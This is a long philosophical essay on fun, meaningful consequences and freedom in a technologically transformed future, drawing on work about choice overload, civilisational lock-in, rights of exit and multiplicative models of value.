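Some options are dangerous as well as distracting. Yudkowsky's "Devil's Offers" is about John C. Wright's science-fiction series *The Golden Oecumene*. Adults in Wright's utopia can ask powerful machines for almost anything, including edits that destroy their own judgement, and nobody may cure them against their will. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Devil's Offers* (MinibearRex, 2013), the danger is an environment where one failure of resolve in a lifetime can lead to permanent addiction.

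As with dangerous climbs, small risks add up over a long life. Suppose Mara has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting such an offer on any given day. The chance that she has accepted one is about 2% after fifty years, 31% after a thousand years, and 97% after ten thousand.

Yudkowsky recommends "difficult locks", which would make people do the dangerous part themselves. For example, nobody would sell a device for stimulating the brain's pleasure centres or tell people where those centres are, so anyone who wanted one would have to study neuroscience and build it. He distinguishes between stopping people from using powers they have developed themselves, which may be too much interference, and giving them those powers too early. Letting people sell the powers to each other falls somewhere in between.

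A reader asked Yudkowsky whom people should trust to remove their choices. He answered that adults are very rarely justified in taking options away from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, though he thought a benevolent superintelligence might reasonably decline to offer some things. The distinction between declining to offer something and forbidding it is useful, but it is less clear in Mara's town, where one system supplies everything and nobody else will offer what it declines to. The residents could deal with this by deciding for themselves, in advance, which offers they never want to receive, and making that decision slow to reverse.

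### Do long menus make people unhappy?

*Harmful Options* starts from Barry Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice* (2004). Yudkowsky said he had not read the book but knew some of the research behind it. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop. When the table had 6 jams, about 30% of the people who stopped there bought a jar, compared with about 3% when it had 24.

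Later experiments often failed to find anything similar. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. On average, having more options made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But the results varied a lot, with some experiments finding harm and others finding that people preferred having more options.

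Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation, using 99 comparisons with 7,202 participants. They found that long menus do more harm when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult, when people don't know what they like, and when they want to make as little effort as possible. Once they allowed for these factors, the overall effect was no longer negligible. This is compatible with the earlier average, since harm in some conditions can cancel benefits in others.

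In Mara's example, options are valuable because she is unsure what she likes, but people who are unsure what they like are also among the most likely to be overwhelmed by a long menu. A machine could reduce this problem by showing Mara five holidays instead of five thousand and keeping the rest available if she asked, although whoever picks the five would have a good deal of influence over where she goes.

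Most of these experiments had people choose between things like jams or chocolates, and measured how satisfied they were, how much they regretted their choice, or whether they put it off. They are weak evidence about choosing a religion or a career, and they have no bearing on whether options are good in themselves, since a person could be anxious about a choice and still be better off for having it.

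### Options for a civilisation

A civilisation can also make choices that leave its values or institutions impossible to change, a state called lock-in. Past societies were confident about many things that now seem monstrous, such as slavery. If one of them had been able to fix its values for ever, nobody could have corrected them. Rulers have never had that power, because they die and their successors disagree with them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, warns that advanced AI could enforce commitments indefinitely.

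This is Mara's choice on a much larger scale. If people don't yet know which future is best but will know more later, they have reason to put off decisions they can't reverse. MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes time to work out what a good future would be. MacAskill has since introduced the broader idea of "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it could take. He compares viatopia to the education of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life.

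Viatopia involves more than keeping options open, because keeping every option open would leave tyranny possible. MacAskill also wants society to be able to steer away from terrible futures and to have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid wars.

Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more recent precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. A law could also expire after computers had done a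 certain amount of processing, instead of on a calendar date.

Forethought also recommends delaying large claims to resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country to capture much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting anyone. Countries could agree on restrictions that take effect only if the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of the Earth's. These wouldn't affect today's satellites, and might be easier to agree on while nobody knows which country would be first.

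Expiry dates have the drawback that they apply to good laws as well as bad ones, so a ban on slavery would lapse if enough people failed to renew it. Forethought recommends temporary terms mainly for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems, and that recommendation seems right.

### The price of delay

A civilisation, like Mara, has to gain more from waiting than it loses. Bostrom calculated in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that, for someone who wants as much happiness as possible over all time, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could be so long that almost any delay is small beside it. But the losses fall on the people who live through the delay. Roughly sixty million people die every year, and they would lose far more than they gained from a reflection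 that held back cures for a century. The long reflection is easier to defend if it lets medicine advance and postpones only choices like how to settle other galaxies.

Delay can also be risky. Suppose that deciding now would be worth 6 and deciding after reflection would be worth 8, but that each century of waiting carries a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing of value. Waiting is then better only if the chance of avoiding disaster is above 75%, so people could wait up to about 2,900 years. If the risk were 5% a century, they could wait up to about 560 years.

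These sums assume that the people who eventually decide will choose well. Waiting would be worth 6, the same as choosing now, if they chose at random between a and b, and only 4 if they always chose the worse option. So a generation that keeps its options open is trusting its successors to be right more often than not. That trust would be misplaced if a dictator took over in the meantime, which is why Forethought's list of ways to keep options open begins with preventing autocracy.

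A more awkward problem is that the waiting period may itself require irreversible choices. To make the world safe enough for a long reflection, somebody would have to stop every country and company from building dangerous weapons or claiming other star systems. An institution strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to stay in power permanently, in which case the attempt to avoid lock-in would have caused it. Forethought acknowledges a similar danger in its proposals for slowing down an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. One way to slow it would be to let a single country or project take a clear lead, but that could produce one extremely powerful body. MacAskill proposes dividing power within the leading country or among a coalition of democracies. This would reduce the danger, but sharing the power to enforce a pause also creates more people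 who might break it.

Somebody also has to decide when the reflection is over. In principle it should end when people would expect to lose more by waiting another year than they would gain from what they learned. But people who disagree about what is valuable will disagree about both amounts. Someone who thinks empty galaxies are a terrible waste will want to stop long before someone who is afraid of filling them with the wrong things. The people in charge may also have their own reasons to prolong the reflection. A renewal clause like Jefferson's would limit their power, because the pause would lapse unless people voted to continue it, but then anyone who wanted to start settling the stars would only have to block the vote.

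## The right to opt out

People who lose a vote on when to settle the stars may not want to live with the result. In many descriptions of a good future, they don't have to, because anyone who dislikes the new world can opt out and keep living as before.

Opting out requires different things depending on what a person refuses. Someone who leaves a community needs another place that will take her. Someone who declines a technology can stay where she is, but her neighbours must be willing to go on dealing with her without it. Opting out of a transformed society takes land and enough like-minded people to keep an older way of life going. Opting out of life itself requires other people and their machines to stop keeping her alive, and it is irreversible. It is harder to protect someone who refuses a new technology or society while others around her adopt it than someone who leaves a community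 that stays as it was.

### Keeping one's old life

The promise appeals to people because it seems to guarantee that progress harms nobody:

1. After the change, each person may either take up the new life or keep her old one.
2. If she keeps her old life, she is as well off as she was before.
3. She will take up the new life only if it is at least as good for her.
4. So the change leaves nobody worse off.

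Premise 3 assumes that people judge their own good well, which a paternalist would deny. Premise 2 fails even if they do. Suppose Rosa lives in an old-fashioned village with twenty close friends. Her life there is worth 10 points to her, and it loses half a point for each friend who leaves for a town like Mara's. Life in the town would be worth 4, so at first she has no reason to go. Once thirteen friends have left, village life is worth only 3.5, and she leaves too. Nobody forced her, and she took the better option at every stage, but she ends up 6 points worse off than when she started.

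The village could prevent this by forbidding her friends to leave, but then they would have no opt-out. Machines could replace them, but Rosa wanted the friends themselves. Defenders of the argument therefore have to concede that an opt-out protects people from being forced to go along with others, but not from being left behind. It guarantees only what a person can have without other people's cooperation, such as her unaltered body and her books.

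### Leaving or complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, school or government gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or complain and try to change it, which he calls voice. Exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen to customers who might go elsewhere, but it can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railway could survive without them because the state paid for its losses.

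If Rosa's boldest friends leave first, those who remain may find it harder to stand up to the village elders. A right to leave helps the people who use it, but it helps those who stay only if their own departure would hurt the community.

### A world of many communities

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick bases a theory of utopia on the freedom to leave. He asks the reader to imagine that she can create any world she likes, with any inhabitants, on condition that they can do the same. If she created a world in which everybody served her, its inhabitants would imagine a better one and move there. A world lasts only if its members can't think of another lasting world they would rather join. People differ too much for a single community to suit them all, so Nozick concludes that "utopia will consist of utopias". The closest real-life equivalent is a framework in which people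 may found any kind of community but may not force anyone to stay. Communities within it can be as strict as their members like.

Nozick knew that real communities are harder to leave than imaginary worlds. Moving is expensive, there are only so many places to go, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the others. He thought a central authority might have to enforce the right to leave.

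Alexander filled in the details in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an unknown group of islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up communities that ban sexual deviancy, libertarians set up communities without regulations, and some dieters set up one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. A united government, UniGov, stops the communities from invading or polluting one another. It also stops them from broadcasting at one another, so each community can decide how much it hears from outside.

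UniGov's most important job is to look after children. In Alexander's example, conservative Christians have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov will destroy any community that tries to stop her. Children may not know that they can leave, so every child must also take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital admits anyone who has nowhere else to go.

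Alexander hopes that the threat of people leaving will also improve the communities they stay in, since a factory owner has to treat workers better if they can all leave for free. But he doubts that many people would use the right. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. He considers Archipelago a useful ideal to move towards, not a practical plan.

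### Whether permission to leave is enough

Political theorists have argued about exit mostly in connection with religious and cultural minorities. Chandran Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, argued that a group may run its own affairs, even harshly, as long as its members are free to leave. He later developed this view in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Norton (2021), reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that Kukathas values freedom of association partly because it matters even to people who have no interest in freedom. A traditional fisherman, for example, may have more reason to shield his view of the world from challenges than to seek them out. Living among people who share his beliefs lets him follow his conscience, whether or not he chose those beliefs.

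Kukathas treats this freedom to leave as formal. Nobody may stop a member from going, but leaving doesn't have to be easy. He argues that how much a person would lose by leaving affects whether she will decide to go, but not whether she is free to. This is right about some losses. If Mara's friends throw better and better parties, she loses more by moving away, but she is no less free to go.

Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Groups that treat women badly also tend to give girls less schooling, marry them off early and teach them that obedience is their duty. By the time a woman might want to leave, she has children, no income and little idea how she would live. Okin therefore demanded "realistic" rights of exit. Cannold explains in *Multiculturalism and Feminism* that, on this view, a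 liberal state should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only if those women are truly free to leave and build a life elsewhere.

Okin had already used Hirschman's ideas to explain bargaining in marriage. The spouse who would lose less from a divorce has more say in the marriage. The same is true of a group, so a woman who can't realistically leave one also has less chance of changing it from inside.

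Kukathas's best reply is that a state must interfere a great deal to guarantee members of a group a realistic chance to leave. It has to decide what girls learn and when they may marry, and so impose the value of independence on people who don't share it. He gives toleration priority over a person's control over her own life, which Okin puts first. I think Okin wins the narrower argument about exit, because Kukathas justifies leaving groups alone on the grounds that their members can leave, and that reason doesn't apply to members who can't.

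But people can push her view too far by taking a woman's decision to stay as proof that she could not leave. Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated, using the tradition to change it.

Many women also want an option between submitting to their community's rules and leaving it. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, calls this "gradational exit". A woman might leave a marriage, or withdraw from one practice, and still belong to her community. In Rosa's village, a woman could stay in the choir and go to the festivals but ignore the elders' rules about whom to marry.

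### What a real exit requires

The dispute suggests that we can work out what a real exit requires by listing everything that could still keep a woman from leaving when the law allows her to.

| What she needs | How she could lack it | What very capable machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| To know the alternatives | Her family controls everything she reads | Inform her, or keep her ignorant more thoroughly |
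| To be able to live elsewhere | She has no money, schooling or foreign language | Supply nearly all of it |
| Somewhere to go | Every other place refuses her, or they are all alike | Build new places, but not fill them with people who want her |
| A cost she can bear | She would lose her home, children or friends | Replace the home only |
| Protection | Relatives or officials would stop or punish her | Guard her, or guard the gate |

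Bearable cost is the hardest of these to define. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry distinguished costs that nobody can remove, costs that other people are entitled to impose, and costs that they are not entitled to impose. If a believer thinks that leaving her church will damn her, no law can change her belief. Her friends are entitled to stop seeing her, because they have freedom of association too. But her employer is not entitled to sack her for changing her religion.

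Shared property makes the right to leave harder to protect. Hutterites, a Christian group, own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two men expelled from a colony sued for a share of its assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. The colony had a good claim, since its members had agreed to own nothing individually. But a man who would leave with nothing after thirty years of work there has a strong reason to hide his doubts. Giving departing members a modest sum to start again would protect them without breaking up the colony.

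Mara has never tried to leave her town. She has the skills to live elsewhere, and machines would feed her anywhere. But if the same AI system runs every other town, she can't get away from it by moving. The town might also refuse to let her take Ines, whom she couldn't bear to leave behind.

### Who protects the exit

A world that guarantees people the right to leave everything else must contain one authority that nobody can leave. That authority has to be stronger than any community so that it can stop communities from locking people in. It also can't let a community secede, because the community could then close its gates. A hermit might safely leave on his own, but if he had a child, she would need the authority to guarantee her a way out too.

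People can't threaten to leave UniGov, so exit, which was supposed to be the safeguard against bad rulers, doesn't protect them from it. They have to control it by other means, such as elections, courts and public inspection. Without those, UniGov dominates them even if it rarely interferes. Alexander says that UniGov does very little, but it decides what counts as pollution, what counts as coercion, and what a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" contains. With those powers, it could reshape every community in the archipelago.

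Existing states are not neutral protectors either. Zucker points out that from 1869 Canadian law took away a woman's legal status as an Indian if she married a man without it, along with her treaty rights and her permission to live on reserve land. Parliament repealed the rule only in 1985. This penalty for women came from the state, not from an old Indigenous custom, though the state might later have blamed it on their communities.

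Protection by force can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In 2008 Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of forced under-age marriage, and the courts soon ordered most of the children returned. Zucker argues that states should start by removing the obstacles they have created for women, for example by giving minority women equal access to legal aid and welfare. Removing these obstacles requires much less power than UniGov has.

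One could instead have two protectors and let people move between them, as refugees now move between countries. Each would have some reason to behave well. But the two might fight or agree to return each other's runaways, and preventing either would require a third power above them.

### An ordinary life on Earth

In late 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong claimed a "Right to Normalcy". The writer wants an ordinary life in a biological body on Earth, and would object to being killed even if a simulated copy would live on in bliss near a distant black hole. The claimed right is a moral rather than a legal one, of the kind that makes it wrong to drop iPhones on North Sentinel Island. The island's inhabitants drive visitors away, and India forbids anyone to approach them.

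It is unclear what the right protects. As the writer admits, 2% annual economic growth is normal, but after three centuries it makes an economy about 380 times larger, which is not. An ordinary life also includes colleagues, shops, elections and neighbours who age at the same rate, so people can have one only if enough others want it too. *Stratified Utopia* proposes keeping the resources near Earth for ordinary values and giving distant galaxies to stranger values, which might at least keep people who want ordinary lives together.

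The Sentinelese are a harder case, because they have never heard of what they would be refusing. Some readers of the post replied that the individuals matter, not the culture, and that each islander should have an informed choice. At present nobody could offer that choice without disrupting the islanders' lives and exposing them to diseases they have no resistance to. Better medicine could solve the second problem, but an islander who understood that people elsewhere live for thousands of years would no longer be living as her grandparents did, even if she turned the offer down.

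What the islanders would want if they were fully informed depends on whom we ask and at what age, so asking doesn't settle the matter. One reader guessed that a newborn's informed choice would almost always be to join the wider world, while an adult would rarely choose to join and would also not want outsiders to take every child off the island.

A defender of exit has to concede that leaving the islanders alone does not respect a choice to stay. We can infer from their hostility that they don't want visitors, but not whether they want to die at fifty. Outsiders have to decide for them either way. For now, the danger of contact is a sufficient reason to keep away. If that danger were removed, each generation of outsiders would have to defend its silence to islanders dying of curable diseases.

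### A homeschool in the year 3000

Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines Christian homeschoolers who still meet every Wednesday in the year 3000 and still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. He supposes that AI has not seized power and that its benefits are widely shared. Today such families have to review every book and film, and their children may struggle to find work. With AI, they could have ten thousand exciting novels that never challenge their faith, and a tutor who teaches advanced calculus without mentioning evolution. An AI could also read every message and step in at the first sign of doubt. Nobody would need a job, so isolation would not harm the children economically. And if nobody died, the elders of 2025 could still be in charge.

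Shlegeris's more optimistic friends expect that people who thought carefully enough would give up such beliefs. He replies that most people would keep a belief central to their identity if they had to choose between it and the principle of believing whatever they would believe if they were wiser. The parents would also have a good reason for isolation, since the outside world might be full of media designed to manipulate their children.

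The parents can fairly say they chose this life, but their children did not. Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, although their home community may consider it important that they don't. Alexander's compulsory class is one solution, but it breaks his own rule that no community has to hear more from outside than it wants to. A weekly class would also be weak against a tutor that spends all day contradicting what the class taught. UniGov could provide an equally persuasive machine tutor, but the two machines would then be competing to steer the child.

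Long lives both help and hurt a girl who grows up in the enclave. If she lives for a thousand years, she has more than nine centuries in which to leave. But the elders have just as long to keep her there, so she can't rely on outliving them to get free.

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, warns that states could one day design their members' minds so that they never want to leave. The right to leave would not help such a person, even if she knew the alternatives, had somewhere to go and faced no penalty.

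Anyone who defends the right to opt out can't be neutral about how people raise children. They have to let outsiders overrule parents at least enough to tell children what other ways of life exist, and they have to forbid anyone to build minds that can't want to leave. Some communities will not survive these rules, and their members will be right to say that a system that promised to let them live as they wished has made it impossible to pass on their way of life.

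### Dying where nobody has to

Defenders of life extension sometimes treat death as the ultimate opt-out. In an excerpt from his book *Eclipse of Man* published in The New Atlantis, Charles T. Rubin complains that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, enjoy pointing out that anyone who objects to indefinite life will be "perfectly free to die".

In Mara's town, a person who wanted to die of old age would have to ask the machines to stop repairing her. This is close to refusing medical treatment, which competent adults can already do in many countries. The argument against forcing treatment on Leo also supports letting her refuse repairs.

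But death is a poor substitute for the other exits. Someone who leaves a town can live well in another one and return if she was mistaken. A society whose only exit is death lacks the kind of exit that protects people from bad rulers. Dying at eighty also wouldn't restore the life people had before. A woman of eighty used to have friends and siblings who had grown old with her, but in Mara's town she would be the only old woman in the street, and, by Velleman's argument, her neighbours might keep asking her to explain herself.

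The wish to die often passes. Richard Seiden (1978) followed 515 people who had been restrained from suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Over thousands of years, many people who are glad to be alive will have a month in which they are not. If the right to die worked like Alexander's free plane ticket, available at once and without questions, they could end their lives during that month. A long wait, like the one suggested for Leo, would protect them, especially if they had help and company in the meantime.

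Defenders of exit must therefore concede that this exit can't be as open as the others. Whoever decides how long the wait lasts has power over the person waiting. That power is tolerable only if the wait has a fixed end, because a ruler who could always demand another year of reflection would have abolished the right.

### Refusers left behind

Rubin's main argument is that competition can force people to enhance themselves even if nobody orders them to. Each group adopts the latest enhancement for fear that its rivals will do so first, and those who refuse fall behind, so refusal becomes unrealistic for almost everyone. Transhumanists reply that people always remain free to drop out, but Rubin thinks this freedom is superficial.

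Competitive pressure can leave people unbearably worse off if they opt out. This isn't coercion in the sense used earlier, because nobody is threatening them to make them comply. Suppose two violinists want the same place in a quartet, and the place is worth 10 to whoever gets it. If neither has enhanced her hands and ears, each has an even chance, worth 5. Enhancement has side effects that subtract 3, but if only one violinist enhances, she is certain to win.

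| | The other refuses | The other enhances |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 5 | 0 |
| She enhances | 7 | 2 |

Each violinist is better off enhancing, whatever the other does, so both enhance and each ends up with 2 instead of 5. Both were free to refuse, but both would have preferred that neither had enhanced.

How much this matters depends on what refusers lose. In a rich world, the rules can guarantee everyone, including refusers, food, medicine and a home. They can also require that doors, courts and hospitals work for people without implants, as many countries now require ramps for wheelchair users. But no rule can guarantee refusers the same chance of winning a contest, or the same influence in an argument with people who think a hundred times faster. Some of that loss wrongs nobody, since a violinist who refuses implants has no right to beat a better player.

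To protect more than this minimum, people would have to limit what others may do to themselves. A quartet could admit only unenhanced players, as chess tournaments ban computers, and players who want the enhancement could form their own. This works because there can be many quartets, but a town has only one council. If its enhanced members can out-argue everyone else, a refuser's vote may have little influence. The residents could agree to keep enhanced people off the council, but this would protect refusers only if nobody could opt out of the agreement.

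## When the three values conflict

A rule that keeps enhanced people off the town council protects people who refuse enhancement but reduces everyone else's freedom. Fun, consequences that matter and freedom also conflict with one another, and a change that increases one often reduces another.

### Four conflicts in Mara's town

Suppose the machines can undo almost anything. If Mara falls, they rebuild her body. If she insults a friend, they can erase the evening from both their memories, as long as both agree. If the residents flood a valley to make a lake and then miss the valley, the machines can restore it within days. People who don't yet know what they want have reason to welcome this. But if Mara can reverse the results of everything she does, she never has much at stake.

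The town could reduce this conflict by having the machines undo deaths and disasters but leave people to mend their own quarrels. The case for keeping decisions reversible is strongest for very large ones, such as who controls other star systems, while the stakes that shape a life are mostly personal. Some conflict would remain, because a climber who knows the machines will rebuild her isn't risking her life.

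Shared projects suffer when anyone can leave at any time. Mara and nine friends want to carve a staircase inside a mountain by hand, which will take ten years and needs all ten of them. If each has a 2% chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that they all stay to the end is about 13%, so a sensible person might not start. Promises would help, but only if breaking them carried a penalty.

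The conflict here is partly within freedom itself, because being able to bind oneself is also an option. The right to leave, as defined earlier, allows leaving to have consequences if they are bearable, so Mara's friends could ask for a year's notice or think less of her for going. A promise to stay for nine hundred years is different because she would have to keep it long after she had stopped caring about staircases.

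The most enjoyable life available may also be a simulated one. Mara would have more fun than she has now in a virtual mountain range with cliffs to suit her skill, and she would have as much freedom, since she could leave whenever she liked. But nothing she did there would affect anyone outside.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly with Fin Moorhouse) describes a similar choice for a whole civilisation. The civilisation could fill its territory with "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective list theorist might think that this future had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist might say the same of a future full of striving, friendship and understanding, because its resources could have supported far more bliss.

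Finally, one person's large effect on the world can limit other people's freedom. Suppose Mara writes a charter that will govern the town for five hundred years. If the town adopts every word, she will have an enormous effect, and ten thousand other people will live under rules she chose. If everyone has an equal say instead, each person has about one ten-thousandth of the influence. No arrangement can give all of them a large share of control over the same thing, but they can all have large effects of other kinds. For example, Mara could write a song that the whole town loves without limiting anyone's freedom.

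### Adding, multiplying and setting a floor

When the values conflict, people need a way to compare a future that has more of one with a future that has more of another. Suppose we score two futures from 0 to 1 on fun, meaning and optionality. In future A, people have thrilling lives and important tasks, but a ruler assigns the tasks and nobody can leave. Future B scores moderately well on all three.

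| Future | Fun | Consequence | Freedom | Sum | Product | Meets a floor of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.081 | No |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.216 | Yes |

A has the higher total score when the three values are weighted equally. Adding the scores suits someone who thinks that each value contributes separately, so that enough fun can make up for any loss of freedom. But if freedom counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others, B has the higher total.

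Multiplying favours B. It fits the view that each value is worth more in the presence of the others, for example because fun means more to people who chose it. It also implies that a future with no freedom is worth nothing, however much fun people have. Multiplying one value's scores by a weight can't change the ranking, since doubling every freedom score would double both products. But the ranking does depend on what 0 means. Suppose even the least free future on the scale had two-thirds as much freedom as the freest, and the same was true of fun and consequence. We would then have to add 2 to every score before multiplying, and A would win by 17.66 to 17.58.

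A minimum freedom score of 0.3 rules out A before anyone compares totals. This fits the belief that people have a claim to some minimum of freedom, regardless of how much other people enjoy themselves. However, the minimum doesn't rank the futures that meet it, so ranking them requires another rule. It also rules out a future that scores 0.29 for freedom but allows one that scores 0.31, although the two barely differ.

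Mara's daughter, Ines, is a problem for both multiplying scores and setting floors. At six, she has a great deal of fun, little freedom and hardly any effect on the world. If she scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.009, one twenty-fourth of the product for B, and a floor of 0.3 would rule her life out. Neither result is an acceptable judgment of a happy childhood. One could score whole lives instead of single years, or judge children by how much freedom suits their age, but either change would mean admitting that the raw scores don't determine how good a life is.

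### How one flaw could spoil a future

Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication to reach a much larger claim in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), their essay in Forethought's series. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. A future has half that value if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

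In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average product shrinks quickly as more factors are added. The last column is derived from the same model.

| Number of factors | Average product | Chance that the product exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.3% |
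| 5 | 0.031 | 0.08% |

With five factors, a future better than three-quarters of the others still has a value of only about 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person who has good friends, enough money and a healthy body but suffers from severe depression. That one serious problem can make her life much closer to an average life than to the best ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, science advances, and there are no wars. This future would do very well on fun and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it might still miss most of what is possible, and the people in it might never notice. It might, for example, leave billions of galaxies empty, ban the most valuable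 experiences, or give digital minds much worse lives than they could have had. If that is right, a future could score well on fun, consequence and freedom and still be far from the best.

The paper acknowledges that its conclusion is not intuitive. It implies that we should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction, rather than the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. The paper adds that hoping for a gamble doesn't make it right to take it with other people's lives. It also assumes that any two futures can be ranked, which it calls a substantive assumption. Someone who knows everything about two futures may still think that neither is better and that they aren't equal.

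The simple model also assumes that the factors are independent, but they may rise and fall together. For example, a town's leaders have more reason to make it enjoyable if residents can leave. If the three factors always had the same score as each other, the average product would be 0.25 instead of 0.125, and the chance of a mostly great future would rise from 3.3% to about 21%. How fragile a good future is therefore depends on how societies work as well as on ethics.

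Another reply is that value has a ceiling, and a hundred billion flourishing people might already be close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that this depends on how we count bad things. Suppose a civilisation occupies the roughly 10^22 stars it could reach, and one star system, or one part in 10^22, is filled with misery. If goods have a ceiling but we count bads separately, that one system could stop the future from being mostly great. If we subtract the bads before applying the ceiling, a tiny change in the balance could move a vast civilisation from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. They find this odd too, and conclude that a great future is probably a narrow target on most plausible views.

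A future with only a small fraction of the value of the best possible one can still be very good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that describing a future as such a fraction can make it sound barren, even though its joy and discovery would be real. A reader asked why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss instead of steadily improving the society they have. Moorhouse hopes that the two aims recommend similar actions, such as preventing a few people from taking all the power.

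The reader pointed out that they may not, because the nearest improvement can lead away from the best result. This could easily happen in Mara's town. Each time the residents let the AI system arrange a little more of their lives, they might gain more in fun than they lose in freedom. After enough of these changes, they would be living in something like A and might be unable to get out.

### A proposal for floors and vetoes

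*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) would forbid some of these trade-offs. It proposes a way to judge AI projects once machines can do much of the valuable thinking. Evaluators would compare what happens to each affected group with what would have happened without the project, and report health, relationships, meaning and other dimensions separately. They could trade one dimension against another only above certain minimums.

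Ruan proposes four kinds of floor. Basic floors cover needs such as health and material security, and agency floors cover consent, exit and freedom from manipulation. Distributional floors stop planners from dismissing severe harm to a minority just because many others gain a little, and planetary floors protect the natural systems that people depend on. Future A would fail the agency floor because nobody can leave it. Ruan doesn't propose a floor for fun, which seems reasonable because people like Leo can live well with little of it.

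Ruan also allows steep penalties instead of a sharp cutoff, which would avoid the strange jump between 0.29 and 0.31. For example, we could add up the scores and subtract twice each score's shortfall below 0.3. A would drop from 1.9 to 1.5, below B, but a future with a freedom score of 0.29 would lose only 0.02. With penalties, though, enough fun could once again make up for almost any loss of freedom, so people who regard coercion as a violation of rights will prefer a veto.

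Somebody has to set the minimums. Ruan wants democratic procedures, independent audits and rights of appeal, but acknowledges that governments, firms or majorities could still choose minimums that suit them. Almost any policy also has some chance of pushing somebody below a minimum, so a veto that ignored probability would forbid nearly everything.

### Adding up across people and time

The scores so far describe a whole future rather than the individual people in it. Suppose half the people in a town have perfect fun and no freedom, while the other half have perfect freedom and no fun. The town's average is 0.5 for each value, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But each resident's product is 0, because nobody has both. Anyone who thinks that the values improve one another within a life should combine them for each person before adding up the results.

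Adding up value across people is a separate difficulty. A thousand lives worth 0.8 each total 800, while a hundred thousand lives worth 0.01 each total 1,000, so the second group is better if we rank by total value. Taken far enough, ranking this way leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. As Arrhenius states it in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, for any population of people with very good lives, there is a better population in which everyone's life is barely good.

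Using the average avoids this, but it implies that adding someone with a life worth 0.7 to the first group would make things worse, even if she were glad to be alive and harmed nobody. The online survey *Population Ethics* also describes variable-value theories, which are close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

*A Formula for Fun* (2026), a forum post that began as a joke, is an attempt to write down one writer's preferences about the long-run future. The writer uses "fun" for any truly good experience and imagines a field that gives the amount of fun at every place and moment. One could add up the field, count the different kinds of good experience in it, or measure how fast it is growing. Growth alone seems the weakest choice, since it would rank a life that improved from 0.1 to 0.2 above one that stayed at 0.9.

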